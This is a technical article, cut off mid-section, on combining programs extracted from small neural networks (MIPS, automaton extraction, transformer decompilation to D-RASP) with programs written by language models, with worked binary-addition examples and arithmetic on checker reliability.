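# Combining programs distilled from neural networks with programs written by language models

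## Two ways to make a program, and the case for using both

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program from a statement of what it should do. The field dates back to the logician Alonzo Church in 1957, and for decades synthesizers usually searched through possible programs or proofs until they found one that fit. Two newer methods use machine learning instead. In one, a neural network trains on examples of a task, and a separate procedure extracts the algorithm the network learned and writes it as ordinary code. In the other, a language model such as OpenAI's GPT-5 writes the code directly.

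The two methods work from different material, which gives some reason to expect them to fail on different tasks. If so, a programmer who uses both would get more correct programs, or better grounds for trusting them, than one who uses a single method. It is unclear how far this holds in practice, and the answer has changed as language models have improved.

### Stating the task

A synthesizer starts from a specification, which states what the program must do. *Program Synthesis* (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, 2017) surveys the many forms a specification can take. Prose, examples and logical formulas matter most for the two learning methods. One small task that shows how these forms differ is adding two binary numbers, each a list of ten bits with the lowest bit first.

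The prose specification, "add two ten-bit binary numbers", is quick to write and easy to read. But some sums need an eleventh bit, and the specification doesn't define whether the program should drop that bit, append it or report an error.

An example pairs an input with its correct output. Looking only at the three lowest bits, written lowest first, 0,1,0 plus 1,0,0 gives 1,1,0 (2 + 1 = 3). Addition fits this example, but so does a program that puts a 1 wherever either input has a 1. A second example, in which 1,1,0 plus 1,0,0 gives 0,0,1 (3 + 1 = 4), rules that program out because it requires carrying. Such ambiguity is severe in practice. Gulwani and colleagues write that in FlashFill, the Microsoft Excel feature that infers text transformations, the single example "John Smith" → "Smith, J." may fit millions of programs, most of which overfit the example and miss what the user meant. The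 ten-bit adder has 1,048,576 possible pairs of inputs, and any shorter list of examples leaves the outputs for some pairs unspecified.

For the logical formula, let v(x) = x₀ + 2x₁ + 4x₂ + … + 512x₉ be the number that a list of bits x represents. The program P must satisfy v(P(a, b)) = (v(a) + v(b)) mod 1024 for all ten-bit lists a and b. This covers every input, and the "mod 1024" means that P drops the eleventh bit. But somebody has to write the formula. This is easier for addition because arithmetic already has a notation. For most software, as Gulwani and colleagues observe, a complete formal specification often looks to the user as complicated as the program itself.

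### What goes in and what comes out

A distilled synthesizer, which produces a program by way of a trained neural network, takes in a great many examples. The clearest case is MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), which Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) built and tested in *Opening the AI Black Box*. MIPS trains a small recurrent network, a kind of neural network that reads a sequence one element at a time, and converts the network's internal states and update rules into a short Python program. Training takes 10,000 or 20,000 steps on batches of 4,096 examples, so each network processes roughly 41 or 82 million sequences, counting repeats. MIPS receives no human-written code, yet for binary addition it arrived at the ripple-carry adder, the schoolbook procedure of adding column by column and carrying. It has no information beyond what the examples show, so it lacks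 the purpose of the program and the convention for any case that never occurs in the data. It also needs a source of examples, such as recorded measurements or an old program whose source code is lost.

A language-model synthesizer takes a text prompt, which may contain prose, a few examples, a formula or a large existing codebase, and returns source code in whatever language the prompt specifies. When the model works as an agent with tools, it also runs the code, reads the error messages and revises. Because the model was trained on a vast body of human writing and code, the words "binary addition" can be enough for it to produce a textbook adder without any examples. This advantage shrinks when a task differs from what people usually write. A model that answers straight from a prompt is also limited to the few examples in that prompt, although an agent can load a data file and fit programs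 to it, which narrows the gap with distillation.

Michaud and colleagues compared MIPS with GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model in January 2024, on 62 small tasks with lists of numbers. MIPS solved 32 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo failed. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30, including 11 that MIPS did not. Together they solved 43, which makes combining them look attractive. However, the benchmark favours MIPS because the researchers discarded every task that their networks could not learn, and they state that it can never show MIPS to be better than a language model. MIPS also had far more data to work from. For each task, GPT-4 Turbo received two lists of ten numbers and had three attempts at finding the rule that links them, while the network had millions of sequences. Some of the difference between the two sets of solved tasks may therefore come from what each method received, and would disappear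 if a language model had the same data and the tools to analyse it.

### Checkers, reliability and auditability

Neither method guarantees a correct program. A distilled program can have perfect fidelity, meaning it reproduces the network exactly, and still be wrong because the network was wrong. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) says that language-model outputs also "come with no guarantees". A user therefore has to check them. A checker is anything that accepts or rejects a program, such as a test suite, a model checker (software that explores every state a system can reach) or a proof checker.

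A program can pass a test suite and still be incorrect. For example, an adder might give the right sum except when a carry starts in the lowest column and runs to the highest. This requires a 1 from both numbers in the lowest column and a 1 from exactly one of them in each of the next eight, which happens for one pair of inputs in 1,024. If a program fails on a fraction ε of inputs, it passes n random tests with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The faulty adder would therefore pass a hundred random tests about 91 percent of the time, and a thousand about 38 percent of the time.

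Published programs for addition include both approximate and exact ones. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) extracts Python programs from a specially built transformer, the type of network that also underlies language models. Its program for binary addition scores 0.99 on the test set, so it still gets some sums wrong. Michaud and colleagues proved their addition program correct on all valid inputs, which was possible because addition has a formula they could check the program against.

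Even a stronger checker can accept a useless program if the specification allows it. Egolf and colleagues asked language models for state machines that satisfy formulas about behaviour over time, and used a model checker to verify the answers. A machine that gets stuck can satisfy such formulas trivially, because it never goes on to do anything that would violate them. The researchers therefore ran the checker with a setting that rules out such solutions.

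Anyone who relies on accepted programs needs to know their reliability, meaning how often an accepted program is correct. This differs from the share of tasks solved, because a method that returns few programs can still be highly reliable. Reliability depends on the candidates as well as the checker. If a share s of candidates is correct, and the checker accepts every correct candidate and a fraction f of the wrong ones, reliability is s / (s + (1 − s)f). If the checker accepts one in ten wrong candidates, reliability is 97.6 percent when 80 percent of candidates are correct, but 71.4 percent when only 20 percent are. Passing the same test suite is therefore weaker evidence that a program is correct on hard tasks, where fewer candidates are correct.

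Auditability is how well a reviewer can establish what a program does and why the checker accepted it. Distilled programs are easier to audit because they are short, but they can be strange to read. In Zhang and colleagues' work, the raw program that decides whether two neighbouring bits differ is a sum of products of decimals such as 0.41 and 3.57. Computer algebra then simplifies it to x + y − 2xy, which a reviewer can confirm by trying all four pairs of bits.

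With language models, the difficulty is more the volume of code to review. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. In it, 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones, and 47 percent said that their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, which probably explains its emphasis on review. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides better evidence, drawn from work records at 718 firms. Review became the bottleneck after these firms adopted coding agents. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision.

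### Three ways to combine the methods

The simplest combination is to run both synthesizers and keep every program the checker accepts. This works better when the methods fail on different tasks and the checker is strong. With a weak checker, adding a second method can solve more tasks but make the accepted programs less reliable. Suppose there are 200 tasks and the checker accepts one wrong program in ten. The main method gets 160 right and 40 wrong, and the checker accepts 4 of the wrong ones, so 160 of 164 accepted programs are correct (97.6 percent). The other method tries the remaining 36 tasks and gets 6 right and 30 wrong, of which the checker accepts 3. Now 166 of 173 accepted programs are correct (96.0 percent). Reliability falls because the leftover tasks are the hard ones and each wrong program is another chance for the checker to err.

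The gain from adding a second method also depends on which method one already has. Egolf and colleagues gave 433 tasks to ltlsynt, a symbolic synthesizer that derives programs by logic and uses no language model. It produced solutions for 396, including 143 that neither GPT-5 nor a smaller language model solved. GPT-5 solved five that ltlsynt missed. Adding ltlsynt to GPT-5 would therefore help far more than adding GPT-5 to ltlsynt. These figures illustrate the point but do not measure the gain from combining distillation with language models, because ltlsynt does not distil networks and GPT-5 had only one attempt per task and output format.

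Choosing one method in advance avoids running the other, which can matter because MIPS, for example, trains five networks at every size it tries. The choice requires a feature of the task that is visible beforehand and predicts which method will succeed. It is easy when there are too few examples to train a network to distil, or when the only description of the task is a mass of data, which removes much of a language model's advantage. For tasks between these extremes, the choice has to be based on a record of which method succeeded on similar tasks. Even a perfect choice would solve no more tasks than running both methods with a perfect checker.

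The remaining option is to use both methods, run the finished programs on the same inputs, and compare their outputs. Wherever the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong or the specification was unclear. For example, if one adder drops the eleventh bit and the other keeps it, the difference exposes the gap in the prose specification. Nobody needs to know the right answers in advance, so comparison is useful where a checker is weak or missing. However, the two programs need to fail on different inputs. If each fails independently on 1 percent of inputs, both fail on one input in 10,000. But if they share the same misunderstanding, both fail on the same one input in 100, and comparing them doesn't reveal the errors. Someone also has to decide what happens when the programs disagree, and sometimes the only sound answer is to hand the task to a person.

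Running both methods extends coverage to tasks that only one can solve, but comparing their programs requires a usable program from each. On the benchmark of 62 tasks, MIPS and GPT-4 Turbo both produced a correct program for only 19.

### The position in late 2026

Language models are far ahead in everyday programming. More than 40 percent of pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub in September 2026 began with an agent's first draft, up from 17 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Google said in April that AI generated 75 percent of its new code, subject to engineers' approval, though EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) points out that the industry-wide share has not been measured. The tasks have also grown longer. The evaluator METR noted in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that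 the tasks behind its original measurements mostly took human contractors eight hours or less, and that it had to build more tasks as capabilities advanced.

Distillation is still a laboratory method for small networks. The largest network that MIPS needed on its benchmark had a hidden state of 81 numbers. More recent work has moved from recurrent networks to transformers, but these are also small. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) recover readable programs from models with at most four layers. They think it is unlikely that a whole language model could be expressed as a simple program of this kind.

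GPT-4 Turbo's failures of January 2024 are therefore weak evidence about what an agent cannot do now. A second method could plausibly still help in two cases. The first is a task whose behaviour exists only as data, with no description for a language model to work from. The second is a program important enough to justify building an independent version, without human code, to check the one in use. Little published work pairs exactly these two methods. Most of the evidence comes from studies that compare language models with symbolic synthesizers, or that compare programs written by several language models.

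## Extracting a program from a recurrent network

MIPS turns examples into Python code without anyone inspecting the network by hand, so it shows every step that a distilled synthesizer needs. *Opening the AI Black Box*, by Michaud and colleagues, describes four stages: training a small recurrent network, simplifying its weights, reducing the network to a finite state machine (a device that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads symbols), and searching for short formulas that reproduce the machine's rules.

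### Training a small network

At step i, the network combines the input xᵢ with its hidden state, a short list of numbers that serves as its memory, and then computes an output yᵢ from the new hidden state:

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)

yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

The hidden state starts at zero. f and g are small feed-forward networks that stay the same at every step. In binary addition, xᵢ is the pair of bits in column i and yᵢ is one bit of the sum. Since f takes only the current column and the previous hidden state as input, h has to contain any information needed from earlier columns, which for addition is the carry.

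With discrete inputs and lists of fixed length, the hidden state can take only finitely many values, so tables could replace f and g. In raw form these tables would be useless, because each of the million or so pairs of ten-bit numbers might leave the network with a slightly different hidden state. The tables become small because input sequences with the same consequences tend to lead to nearly the same hidden state. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) analyses this in a network that tracks parity (whether it has seen an odd or even number of 1s). Once two sequences lead to the same hidden state, the same later inputs will keep their hidden states identical, because the network has no other record of the past. If enough sequences merge, a finite set of states can handle lists of any length.

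Smaller networks are easier to convert, so MIPS looks for the smallest one that can do the task. Five whole numbers describe a network's size: the number of values in the hidden state, and the width and depth of f and of g. The permitted ranges allow 75,497,472 combinations. MIPS ranks them, giving most weight to the depth of g, then the depth of f, then the size of the hidden state, and finally the two widths. It moves up the ranking in increasingly large steps, training five networks with different random seeds at each size it tries. When one of them gets all 65,536 lists in a test batch right, MIPS uses binary search to look for a smaller size that also works. Because training depends on chance, the resulting network is small but not always the smallest possible.

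The size of the hidden state often fits the task. The smallest network MIPS found for returning the element from k steps back had k + 1 numbers in its hidden state, one for the current element and one for each of the k before it. Sixteen of the 62 benchmark tasks needed only a single number.

Here, a network has "perfect" accuracy if it makes no errors on a single batch. A network that errs on one list in 100,000 would pass this test about 52 percent of the time, so the network can already contain errors before extraction begins.

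### Simplifying the weights

The weights of a freshly trained network look random, and part of that randomness has nothing to do with the algorithm. One network might store a carry as the number 1. Another might store it as 5 and divide by 5 whenever it uses the carry, and the two would give identical outputs. More generally, any invertible matrix A can recode the hidden state as h′ = Ah, as long as the surrounding weights compensate. Suppose f is affine (a linear map plus a constant) and g begins with a linear layer:

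f(h, x) = Wh + Vx + b

g(h) = G(Uh + c)

The compensating weights are then W′ = AWA⁻¹, V′ = AV, b′ = Ab and U′ = UA⁻¹. Since U′h′ = UA⁻¹Ah = Uh, G receives the same input as before. Training in effect picks A at random, and MIPS can pick a better one. *Automated Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Liao, 2024), an MIT thesis on the same conversion, describes the goal as a simplified normal form. This is similar to reducing a fraction to its lowest terms.

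MIPS applies five of these clean-up steps, or normalizers, in a fixed order. The first, whitening, rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction, only to make the next calculation more stable.

The next normalizer, which simplifies the network most, puts W into Jordan normal form. Ideally, A would make W diagonal, so that each number in the hidden state evolves without affecting the others. But some matrices can't be made diagonal, including the shift matrix, which moves every stored number along by one place. A network that has to remember its last few inputs needs this kind of matrix. Jordan normal form accommodates it by allowing 1s just above the diagonal.

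Trained weights are only approximately right, and Jordan normal form is very sensitive to small errors. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (δ, 0) is a shift when δ is exactly zero. For any other δ, however small, it has two distinct eigenvalues, √δ and −√δ, and its normal form is diagonal. A tiny training error could therefore make a program that remembers inputs appear to do something else. MIPS avoids this by treating deviations below a generous threshold of 0.7 as zero.

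The Toeplitz normalizer then simplifies V where it can, so that an input enters the memory in fewer places. It does this with matrices that have equal entries along each diagonal and zeros below the main one, because these leave a Jordan block unchanged. De-biasing then removes any part of the constant b that W would erase at the next step, and adjusts c to compensate. Finally, quantization rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number to that number.

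The first four normalizers only recode the network, so in principle they don't change its outputs, but rounding can change them slightly. The algebra applies fully only when f is affine. Addition needs a nonlinear f because a carry is not a linear function of the bits. In such cases MIPS calculates W as if f had no nonlinear parts, and the result may be less tidy.

### Finding integers in the hidden state

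At this point the hidden states are still decimals, and a program needs whole numbers or bits. MIPS looks for a regular grid, or lattice, on which the hidden states lie. Michaud and colleagues call this part of the system an integer autoencoder.

In a one-dimensional example, the hidden state takes only the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between pairs of points are 1.5, 3.0, 4.5 and 6.0, and Euclid's algorithm finds the largest number that divides all of them. Dividing 4.5 by 3.0 leaves a remainder of 1.5, which divides 3.0 and the other gaps exactly, so the step is 1.5. Subtracting one step from the first point leaves an offset of 0.2. The hidden state is then h = 1.5k + 0.2, with k equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5. No input in the sample produced k = 3, but the formula gives its position as 4.7.

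The offset is partly arbitrary. The formula h = 1.5k + 1.7, with k equal to 0, 1, 3 and 4, fits just as well, and so does a lattice that counts downwards. These choices remain in the finished code. For example, the program that MIPS produced for a running total starts at 884, subtracts each input, and outputs 884 minus the result.

Noise makes the problem harder. Suppose training leaves the two middle points at 3.21 and 6.19. The gaps between neighbours are now 1.51, 2.98 and 1.51. Twice 1.51 is 3.02, which differs from 2.98 by 0.04. If MIPS treats 0.04 as zero, it gets the correct step of about 1.5. If it doesn't, Euclid's algorithm continues to a step of 0.01, which would fit almost any set of points. MIPS therefore tries tolerances from 0.001 to 1 and keeps the lattice with the shortest description, counting both the size of the integers and the remaining error. The lattice with a step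 of 0.01 fits perfectly but needs integers in the hundreds, so MIPS chooses the coarser one.

When the hidden state has several numbers, the points form a skewed grid, h = Ak + b, where k is now a list of integers and the columns of the matrix A are the edges of one grid cell. (Here A and b are different from the A and b of the normalizers.) MIPS now compares areas or volumes instead of gaps, using the shapes spanned by differences between points. These are all whole multiples of one cell's area or volume, so a common divisor again gives the cell's size. Applying the same divisions to the difference vectors gives the cell's edges.

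When f is affine, an input x that arrived j steps ago contributes WʲVx to the current hidden state, so MIPS can read the edges of the grid directly from the weights as V, WV, W²V and so on. In the task of adding the last two numbers, V and WV are substantial and the later terms are close to zero, so the hidden state holds two integers.

### From clusters to an adder

Tasks on bits usually produce separate clusters instead of a long grid. For binary addition, 10,000 recorded hidden states fall into four tight clusters. Four clusters can encode two bits, so MIPS tries all 24 ways of assigning 00, 01, 10 and 11 to them and keeps the one that leads to the shortest program.

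In the winning assignment, one bit is the output for the current column and the other is the carry into the next. The training data doesn't label these bits, so a reader identifies them from what they do. Four states and four possible pairs of input bits give a lookup table for f with 16 rows. The table can be simplified because the previous output bit never affects the next state, which depends only on the number of 1s among the old carry and the two input bits.

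| 1s among old carry and two input bits | New output bit | New carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

MIPS then turns each column into a formula by Boolean regression. It can always get a correct formula by writing out every row whose result is 1 and joining the rows with "or". For the carry, that gives four clauses of three terms each. If the order of the inputs makes no difference, MIPS also writes the function in terms of their sum. It returns the shortest correct formula, which for the carry is "the sum is greater than 1". The output bit becomes the exclusive or of the three bits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1.

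The last step places these formulas in a standard loop. With descriptive names and without some redundant copying, the adder reads as follows:

```python
def add(s, t):
    carry = 0
    result = []
    for i in range(10):
        out = s[i] ^ t[i] ^ carry
        carry = (s[i] + t[i] + carry) > 1
        result.append(out)
    return result
```

Suppose the program adds 3 and 1, starting with the lowest bit. The first column has two 1s, so the program writes 0 and carries 1. The second column has one 1 plus the carry, so it again writes 0 and carries 1. In the third column only the carry remains, and the program writes 1. The result begins 0,0,1, which is 4. The loop ends after ten columns and discards the final carry.

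A correct program can be much harder to read than this one. Bitwise AND needs no memory, since each output depends only on the current two bits. But the network that MIPS trained for it had four clusters, and the resulting program tracks two bits of state. It updates one of them with a six-clause formula that refers to the previous step, although this history never changes the output. Choosing the shortest program doesn't help when the network has kept unnecessary information.

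### Formulas for integers

For integers, MIPS first checks whether the table is linear. If so, it fits the coefficients by ordinary regression and rounds them. The resulting program can expose quantities that never appear in the examples. In one task, the input sets the force on an object and the output is the object's position. The program keeps two variables, one of which always equals 72 minus the object's velocity. The training data didn't include velocity, but the network had to compute it to predict the position.

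If the table isn't linear, MIPS does a brute-force search through every valid formula of up to six symbols, built from the variables, constants and operations such as addition, multiplication, remainder and absolute value. It accepts the first formula that matches 100 data points. This search found the rule for a running total modulo 3, for example.

When the search finds no formula within its computing limit, MIPS inserts the formula "a", which just returns the first variable. The resulting Python program runs without errors but gives wrong answers. Because MIPS has no built-in way to abstain, getting a program doesn't mean that the search succeeded. The network is still available, so a user can easily check the program by running both on new inputs and comparing their outputs. This measures only how closely the program matches the network, but it doesn't require knowing the correct answers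 and would quickly expose a fallback formula.

### What the normalizers change

The effect of the normalizers is clearest in a task called Sum_Last5, where each output is the sum of the latest five inputs. Michaud and colleagues extracted a program for this task with and without normalizers. The table shows both programs, where x is the new input and every update uses the old values of the variables.

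| | Without normalizers | With normalizers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | a = 198, b = −11, c = −3, d = 483, e = 0 | all 0 |
| New a | −b + c + 190 | x |
| New b | b − c − d − e + x + 480 | a |
| New c | b − e + 8 | b |
| New d | −b + e − x + 472 | c |
| New e | a + b − e − 187 | d |
| Output | 483 − d | a + b + c + d + e |

The normalized program is easy to understand. Each input enters at a, moves one place per step and drops out after e, while the output is the sum of the values currently stored. Jordan normal form allows this kind of shift.

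The other program is also correct, though few reviewers would see this at a glance. While the inputs are 0, the five variables keep their starting values and the output is 0. If a single 1 arrives, followed by zeros, d drops to 482 for exactly five steps, and then all the variables return to their starting values. The updates only add and subtract, so the effects of separate inputs add together, and each input counts towards exactly five outputs.

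The two programs do the same thing, but one is much easier to audit than the other. In some cases, the normalizers also determined whether MIPS produced a correct program.

### Where the extraction fails

Every network on the benchmark had already scored perfectly on a test batch, so MIPS's 30 failures arose in extraction, not learning. The journal version of *Opening the AI Black Box* lists which part of MIPS was responsible for each task, and success rates differ sharply between parts.

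| Part of MIPS responsible | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 18 | 17 |
| Boolean regression | 15 | 10 |
| Brute-force formula search | 27 | 5 |
| None (MIPS not expected to succeed) | 2 | 0 |

MIPS is thus reliable on linear rules, fair on tasks involving bits, and weak on nonlinear rules for integers. Eleven of the 17 linear tasks it solved require either returning the element from k steps back or summing the last k elements, so the 32 tasks it solved overall are less varied than that number suggests.

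Michaud and colleagues identify two main causes of failure. One is noise or nonlinearity in the hidden states. The points still lie close to a lattice, but MIPS assigns some of them to the wrong integer, which puts a few wrong entries in the lookup table. This happened on the task of subtracting the absolute value of the previous number from that of the current one. The formula is short enough for the search to reach, but the search requires an exact match, so a few wrong entries rule it out. A person could guess the rule from the same table. The researchers suggest training on a narrower range of numbers, which should reduce the distortion.

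The other cause is that some networks don't behave like finite state machines. They store information in a continuous variable, as happened in the tasks of finding which number has appeared most often so far. A network can do such a task by keeping a running score whose levels have no fixed spacing, so there is no common step to find. The researchers propose adding support for floating-point variables to MIPS.

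For tasks on bits, search time is a further limit. A state of b bits has 2ᵇ clusters, and MIPS tries all (2ᵇ)! ways of labelling them. There are 24 assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three, and about 21 trillion for four. At a million assignments per second, four bits would take 242 days. Many of these assignments differ only by swapping or inverting bits, but leaving out such duplicates would still leave 54 billion.

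The benchmark results fit this arithmetic. MIPS found the parity of the last three bits, which requires eight states, but failed on the parity of the last four, which requires sixteen. Michaud and colleagues don't say why it failed on four bits, so this explanation is an inference. In some networks, the clusters form a regular parallelogram whose sides suggest which bit is which, so a better search could avoid trying every labelling.

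### Earlier work on extracting automata

The idea of extracting a machine from a recurrent network is much older than MIPS. In *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992) trained networks to recognise simple formal languages, then extracted automata (finite state machines that accept or reject strings) from the networks.

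Early methods divided the space of hidden states into regions and treated each region as one state. One approach cut every dimension into q equal intervals. With q = 3, a network with eight hidden dimensions has 6,561 regions, and one with a hundred has about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Another approach grouped recorded states into a chosen number of clusters, which works only if the number is right. *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) tested several types of network on seven standard languages and found that, for most types, extraction got worse as the language became more complex.

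Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used L* instead of fixing the regions in advance. L* is a classic algorithm that learns an automaton by asking a teacher whether a given string belongs to the language and whether a proposed automaton is correct. Running the network on the string answers the first question directly.

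For the second kind, Weiss and colleagues compare the proposed automaton with a rough partition of the hidden states, which starts as a single region. When the two disagree about a string, the researchers run the network on it. Either the automaton is wrong and the string serves as a counterexample, or the partition is too coarse and they split one region. Even when the two agree, the automaton may not match the network. For some networks, the process took a long time and produced more than 30,000 states, so the researchers limited its time or size.

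Their results show why fidelity and correctness need separate checks. Some of their networks scored 100 percent on both training and test data but had not learned the intended language. The extraction exposed this by finding short strings that the networks misclassified.

MIPS adds formulas to this tradition. An automaton for Sum_Last5 on the digits 0 to 9 would need 100,000 states, one for each possible run of five digits, so nobody could review its transition table. MIPS splits the state into five variables and describes each with a short rule. But it requires the hidden states to form bits or a lattice, whereas an automaton can have any arrangement of states.

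### Work since 2025

More recent studies have applied extraction to new kinds of data, though none simply runs MIPS on larger networks. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extracts automata from networks whose inputs come from a very large or even infinite set, such as decimal numbers, whereas traditional automata need a short, fixed list of symbols.

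*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026) applies the clustering approach to real language data. A transducer is a finite state machine that writes output as it reads, such as one that turns "run" plus a tag for the third person singular into "runs". The researchers add a training penalty that encourages the network to settle into distinct states, then cluster the hidden states. If a cluster leads to conflicting transitions, a simple classifier splits it. They also run artificial inputs through the network to record more transitions, because a transducer can't process a string if a transition it needs is missing. Leaving out these inputs lowered accuracy by up to eight percentage points on the datasets for word inflection and pronunciation.

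In 21 of the 22 languages tested for word inflection, the extracted transducers beat two versions of an older algorithm that learns directly from examples. In nine languages, they came within five percentage points of transducers that linguistics students had built by hand, spending about forty hours on each. They did much worse at predicting pronunciation from spelling, with accuracy between 6 and 60 percent. The network reads from left to right, so at the "c" in "cat" or "cent" it hasn't yet read the letter that determines the sound.

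The machines are also large. For Cebuano, the extracted transducer had 280 states and the handmade one had 30, although both were right on 86.5 percent of the test words. Ginn and colleagues did not compare their method with a language model, so it is unclear whether one given the same word lists would make different mistakes.

*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) made the largest advance in reliability. Its network controls an agent on an unlimited grid, so it doesn't have to hold the whole problem in its hidden state. At each step, the agent reads one cell, writes a symbol and moves. In the basic version, each symbol selects a matrix, and multiplying the hidden state by that matrix is the only operation.

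The researchers trained one such network on 25 worked examples of binary addition with numbers of at most three digits. It then added numbers of 5,000 digits, the longest they tested. Another network, with 4,335 parameters, learned to simulate any program written for a simple model computer. They trained it on 75 examples drawn from five programs, and it also ran five new programs.

To extract a program without a lattice, Papazov and colleagues record hidden states, link those within a small distance ε of each other, and treat each linked group as one state. They merge groups until each combination of state and symbol leads to a single next state. If they meet a contradiction, they halve ε and start again. A second version of the network works with probabilities, which further training pushes so close to 0 or 1 that the researchers can read off the most likely transition.

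OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then wrote proofs for eight extracted controllers. The proofs cover addition and multiplication in binary and decimal, as well as the simulator, for inputs of any length. They apply to the networks themselves only if the hidden states never drift away from the extracted ones, which the researchers tested but did not prove.

These results depend on much richer training data than MIPS uses. Each example is a full record of what a hand-designed expert program read, wrote and did at every step. The method therefore suits cases where someone can observe a procedure's steps but not its internal state, and it doesn't replace learning from inputs and outputs alone.

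Different algorithms can fit even records this detailed. Papazov and colleagues constructed a 14-state controller for binary addition that matches the expert on every input of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. Most of their trained networks avoided this kind of error, but the researchers did not establish why.

All of these methods depend on a hidden state that the network updates at every step. A standard transformer has no such state, so extracting a program from one means looking for structure elsewhere.

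## Extracting programs from transformers, by algorithm or by language model

A transformer keeps a separate vector for every position in the input, rather than a single hidden state, and later steps can draw on any of these vectors. Its attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, then takes a weighted average of their contents. Small feed-forward networks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) then process each position separately. Extracting a program requires working out where each head gets its information and what the MLPs do with it.

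An algorithm can extract a program from a transformer by rewriting the network's equations as code. A language model can do it by inspecting the weights or attention patterns and writing code to match. The second approach makes a language model part of the distilled synthesizer, so the synthesizer's programs may be less independent of those that a language model writes directly.

### Rewriting the network's equations

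Huang and colleagues use an algorithm to translate each of their small transformers into D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), a programming language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. The transformers have the same design as GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

| Operation | What it does | Matching part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| select | Scores each position's relevance to the current one | Attention head (comparing) |
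| aggregate | Averages a variable over positions, weighted by those scores | Attention head (averaging) |
| element_wise_op | Applies a function to each position separately | MLP |
| project | Turns a variable into scores for the possible outputs | Output layer |

A program starts with two variables. One, token, records the symbol at each position, and the other, pos, records the position's number. Both use one-hot vectors, which are lists of zeros with a single 1. For a variable q at the current position i and a variable k at position s, select computes

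α(i, s) = q(i)ᵀ A k(s)

where A is a matrix. If q and k are both token and A is the identity matrix, the score is 1 wherever the symbol is the same as the current one and 0 elsewhere. If both are pos and A is the identity matrix shifted by one, only the preceding position scores 1. In practice the entries are much larger than 1, so that almost all the weight goes to the position with the highest score.

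Two such selections are enough to copy a list that has no repeated symbols. The first gives every position the symbol just before it. The second finds the earlier position whose preceding symbol matches the current one, and outputs the symbol there. For example, if the program is copying 4, 7, 2 and has just written 7, it finds the position after the original 7 and outputs 2. Huang and colleagues' method found this program automatically, with some special handling for the start and end of the list.

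The translation into D-RASP is exact if layer normalization is linear. Layer normalization divides each vector by its own standard deviation. This normally prevents anyone from splitting the calculation into separate parts, because the divisor depends on all the parts at once. If a constant can replace the divisor without changing the outputs, the vector at each position is a plain sum of terms that trace back to token, pos or an MLP. In the first layer, this sum is Et + Pp, where t and p are the values of token and pos, and E and P are matrices the network has learned. A head uses two more learned matrices, Q and K, to compare this vector with the vector Et′ + Pp′ at another position. The score multiplies out into four terms:

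(Et + Pp)ᵀQᵀK(Et′ + Pp′) = tᵀ(EᵀQᵀKE)t′ + tᵀ(EᵀQᵀKP)p′ + pᵀ(PᵀQᵀKE)t′ + pᵀ(PᵀQᵀKP)p′

Each term is one select operation, and the matrix in brackets is its A. The rows and columns of these matrices stand for symbols and positions, so a person can read them, whereas the network's hidden dimensions rarely have a clear meaning.

The drawback is that the programs get much longer as layers are added. If each layer has four heads and the translation splits each MLP into functions of a single variable, the number of variables grows tenfold with every layer, from 2 to 20,000 after four layers. Each head also needs a select operation for every pair of variables available to it. For finding the most frequent character in a string, the program grows from 56 lines for a one-layer network to 16,201,616 lines for a four-layer network.

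### Pruning the program

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues attach a trainable gate to every connection. A closed gate replaces the signal with a learned constant that doesn't depend on the input. Training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the outputs close to those of the original network, and also learns the constants for layer normalization. To avoid writing out all 16 million lines, the researchers first prune connections between whole components, then paths through the components that remain, and finally individual select operations. Both networks trained to find the most frequent character shrink to equivalent three-line programs that count each symbol and output the most common one.

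The method then tries to replace each remaining matrix and MLP with a primitive from a small library, such as "same symbol" or "previous position". It keeps the replacement if the program still behaves enough like the network. If no primitive fits a matrix, further training pushes its entries towards zero and whole numbers.

Huang and colleagues measure fidelity by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the network give the same answer at every scored position. They prune each network many times with different penalties on open gates and choose the shortest program that reaches a match accuracy of at least 90 percent. If none does, they count the decompilation as a failure.

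One of the shortest results checks nested brackets up to four deep. At each step, it outputs the set of symbols that may come next:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

The empty list in the first line means that there is no select operation. All positions therefore get equal weight, and a1 holds each symbol's share of the string so far, including a marker at the start. The function in the second line applies three rules:

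- An opening bracket may follow if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the marker's share.
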